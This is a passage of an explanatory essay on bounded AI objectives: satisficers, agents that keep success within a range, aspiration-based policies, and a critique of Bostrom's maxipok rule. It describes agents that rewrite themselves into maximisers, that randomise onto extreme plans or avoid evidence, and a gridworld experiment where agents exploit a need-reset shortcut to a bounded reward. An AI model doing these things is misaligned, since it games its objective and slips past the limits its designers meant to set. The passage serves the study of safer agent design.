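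*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a satisficer able to modify itself may choose to become a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so becoming a maximiser is at least as good by the satisficer's own measure, unless others punish agents for being maximisers. If a good plan is hard to find and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself, doing so is the simplest way to reach its threshold.

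Readers of the post objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that it has no reason not to, since becoming a maximiser also meets the threshold. One reader then supplied a case in which a satisficer has to change. We can restate it with chances of success and a threshold of 0.9:

- A fair coin decides what the agent can do. On tails, its chance of success is 0.8.
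- On heads, someone offers it a plan with a chance of 0.9. If it declines, it gets a plan that is certain to succeed.
- A satisficer accepts the first offer, so before the toss its chance is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85, which is too low.
- A maximiser declines the first offer, so its chance is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9, which is enough.

The satisficer should therefore turn itself into a maximiser before the toss. Another reader pointed out that it could instead commit to a whole strategy in advance, including declining the first offer. It would then act like a maximiser here, because only the best strategy reaches 0.9, but the satisficer could still choose freely in problems where several strategies reach that threshold. Armstrong's argument shows that a threshold permits maximising, but not how often a satisficer would choose to maximise.

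A threshold on the chance of success avoids one flaw of a threshold on an average. An agent that wants an average of at least nine paperclips would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ of them, since the average is ten. The utility of a success event can't exceed 1, so a huge outcome can't make up for a tiny chance.

### Keeping the chance within a range

An agent that only has to reach a minimum expected utility can still maximise it, so a designer could add a maximum. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong considers agents that try to keep expected utility within a range. A broom that has to succeed with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 can't simply follow a plan that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

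Such an agent may have no consistent ranking of its options. Suppose three actions succeed with probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the overall chance of success must be between 0.4 and 0.6. One action will be removed at random, and the agent must decide beforehand which it would take from each remaining pair. It can meet its goal by choosing 0 over 0.5, 0.5 over 1, and 1 over 0, which gives an average of 0.5. These preferences are circular, so no utility function represents them. Changing any one of the three choices moves the average out of the range, and no consistent ranking of the actions meets the goal.

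Armstrong also showed that an agent can return to extreme plans by randomizing. With probability 0.93 the broom could follow the plan that succeeds 99.9% of the time, and otherwise do nothing. Its overall chance of success is then 0.929, which is within the range, but it still floods the workshop on most days. If the range applies to the agent's own later estimates, the agent has a reason to avoid evidence. A broom that puts its chance of success at 0.93 shouldn't look into the cauldron, because looking would move the estimate close to 0 or 1.

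*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig et al., 2024) presents a more flexible agent of this type. The user chooses several measures and a set of acceptable expected totals, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most ten euros. A measure can also be whether an event happens, so the user could require the cauldron to be full with probability at least 0.95 and limit the probability of a flood to at most 0.001.

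The agent begins by finding a few policies whose expected totals surround an acceptable point. With a single measure, the policies that maximise and minimise it are enough. At each step the agent picks a candidate action by any method, then works out how often it must take a counteracting action instead. Suppose the chance of success must be 0.8, the candidate leads to a chance of 0.7, and another action leads to 0.95. Taking the candidate 60% of the time gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.8. The agent then works out an acceptable set for the state it has reached and repeats the procedure.

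Dima and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected totals in the acceptable set if the set is reachable, the agent knows the probabilities in its world and the agent never returns to an earlier state. Even an agent whose initial target is only a minimum may later aim below the highest possible value, because the acceptable sets tend to shrink over time.

Because the agent is free to choose among candidates, it can also apply safety criteria. It can favour actions that resemble a trusted default policy, or avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising any of these criteria and suggest using them to weight a random choice.

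They also suggest preferring actions that make the total less variable, which could discourage mixing an extreme plan with a useless one. This doesn't help when there is only one success event, because an event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p) however the agent brings it about. A careful plan that works 93% of the time has the same variance as a lottery between flooding and idleness with the same chance of success. The user has to think of flooding and add it as another event.

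*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a related method for choosing a language model's outputs, which maximises one objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. The paper leaves open whether this reduces the exploitation of faulty rewards. The thresholds protect only what the developer measures, and the method still maximises the main objective.

### Adding "and nothing else was damaged"

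A designer could exclude all harms at once instead of listing them one by one. In *Superintelligence 12*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant proposes telling an agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. The participant argues that an agent too confused to understand this couldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either.

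This is a fair answer to examples that depend on careless wording. In one that Danaher takes from Bostrom, an agent told to make people smile does so by paralysing their faces. When it is banned from interfering with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A general ban on damage covers both methods.

But the general ban is harder to state than the number of paperclips. Every action disturbs something, if only the air, so the designer has to say which disturbances count. The designer also has to specify whose damage counts. If S requires that no damage occurs, the agent has a reason to control everyone else who might cause some. If S excludes only damage caused by the agent, the designer has to define causation.

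Putting every harm into one event also makes all harms equally bad. Suppose one plan is certain to fill the cauldron and flood the workshop. A second plan fills the cauldron without damage half the time and kills someone the other half. The chance of "full, with nothing else damaged" is 0 under the first plan and 0.5 under the second, so the broom chooses the second, which is far worse by Soares's numbers.

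### A test of a bounded reward

Researchers have not yet observed an agent endlessly recounting its paperclips, but Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether agents can exploit a bounded reward through an easy shortcut. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for finishing, they received a "satiation" reward for relieving three artificial needs: to see something new, to pick up an object and to open a door. Each satiation reward equalled the fall in the agent's total need, and these rewards could total at most 0.75 per episode, the level of need at the start.

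Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs learned with the action and 20 of 20 without it. Under the main training settings, the bounded reward helped agents that couldn't reset their needs, but was worse than no extra reward for agents that could.

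The table shows what happened when Metoyer charged the agents for each reset.

| Cost per reset | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too low to help. In a simplified version of the task, the best possible policy stops using the reset once the penalty for it exceeds about 0.011, a value between the penalty that failed and the one that worked.

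The results fit the idea that a cost can do what a bound can't, but for a different reason than in Bostrom's argument. An agent that never finished the task could earn no more than 0.75, while one that reset its needs once or twice and then finished could earn at least 1.46, so the best policy was to complete the task even when resets were free. The agents failed to learn that policy. Their behaviour stayed close to random, apparently because the easy reward left them little to learn from. The experiment is evidence against trusting a bound during training, but it doesn't show what a very capable planner would do.

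### Making sure that things turn out OK

An agent that stops at the right point may still have the wrong goal. A success event divides outcomes into successes and failures, so the agent ignores any differences among the successes or among the failures. Bostrom's maxipok rule shows how much this can matter. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

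In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the rule. They divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of an OK outcome without the action and K₀ the average value of the future if it is OK, and let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities with the action. If a catastrophe has a value of 0, the change in expected value is

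(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first term comes from making catastrophe less likely and the second from making OK futures better. Maxipok counts only the change in probability. The table compares two actions on a scale where the best possible future has value 1.

| Action | P(OK) | Average value if OK | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.240 |
| Make catastrophe less likely | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.243 |
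| Make OK futures better | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.264 |

Under Maxipok, we would choose the first action, although the second adds eight times as much value. To add as much value as the second action just by preventing catastrophe, we would have to raise the probability of an OK outcome to 0.88.

Maxipok can also recommend doing harm. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would make the future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. If V is the value of the future without that government, forming it lowers the expected value from 0.99V to 0.95V, yet Maxipok favours forming it because doing so removes the risk of extinction.

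### When two grades are enough

Maxipok would do well if the future were almost certain to be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we did could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it held, K would hardly change, and the second term would be close to 0. They consider several reasons for believing it. Any civilisation that is good enough might gradually become nearly ideal. Value might have a low upper limit that most surviving civilisations would approach. Or the best uses of resources might be so much better than the rest that only futures devoted to them matter.

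They find none of these convincing. An immortal dictator might never care about what is morally best, and rival groups might split the resources of space between good and poor uses in any proportion. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, adds that an upper limit on goodness need not come with a lower limit on badness. Uncertainty about all these theories also spreads probability over outcomes in the middle of the range.

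MacAskill and Assadi also consider the objection that everything except an existential catastrophe will eventually cease to matter. They reply that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that the first groups to settle other star systems might be able to keep them. Decisions about institutions and values in this century could therefore have lasting effects without causing or preventing a catastrophe.

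The main defence of Bostrom is that he offered maxipok as a rule of thumb. He himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value. A rule of thumb can give the wrong answer in some cases and still guide people better than the alternatives. Rival governments may find it easier to agree on avoiding extinction than on what the best future would be. A defender can also relax Dichotomy. Perhaps most foreseeable lasting mistakes would remove more than nine tenths of the future's value, and so would count as catastrophes.

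How well maxipok works as a rule of thumb depends on how much OK futures differ in value. If their average value were 0.95, raising the probability of an OK outcome from 0.80 to 0.81 would add 0.0095, while raising the average value to 0.96 would add 0.008. Ignoring the second option would then lose little value. If the average were 0.30 and there were real opportunities to raise it, maxipok would leave out most of what is at stake. The reply defends using the rule where nearly all OK futures are very good, but MacAskill and Assadi give reasons to doubt that they are.

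### Replacing the fixed threshold

A higher standard for "OK" would not solve the problem, because wherever we put a fixed threshold, an improvement counts only if it moves a future across it. Suppose OK futures are equally likely to have a value of 0.2 or 0.4, for an average of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.35, only the better ones count as successes. Raising their value from 0.4 to 0.46 increases the average to 0.33, but the chance of success stays the same because they were already above the threshold.

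When the target is uncertain, the chance of success reflects these differences. With the flat target described earlier, here running from 0 to 1, that chance equals the expected value, which is 0.240, 0.243 and 0.264 for the three rows of the maxipok table. An agent maximising this chance now makes OK futures better instead of making catastrophe slightly less likely. It still maximises a probability, so maxipok's mistake comes from the fixed threshold.

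The same change corrects the broom's choice between a flood and a possible death. If we add Soares's numbers to the 1 for a full cauldron, a flood has a utility of −9 and a death −999,999. If we then rescale the utilities so that a death is 0 and a full cauldron without damage is 1, a flood is 0.99999. With a target that has this distribution, the plan that floods the workshop succeeds with probability 0.99999, and the plan that risks a life with probability 0.5.

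The scale has to reach down to the worst possible future. If some futures are worse than extinction, a scale that starts at extinction gives extinction and all of those futures a value of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer extinction to any of them. Extending the scale down to the worst future raises extinction's value above 0. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, no bounded scale can fully represent the differences.

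A graded target also requires the designer to judge how much better one outcome is than another, which a simple success event seemed to make unnecessary. The agent still has no stopping point. The broom would no longer cause a flood just to make the cauldron slightly fuller, but it would still perform any harmless check that raised its chance of success, however slightly, unless the check carried a penalty.
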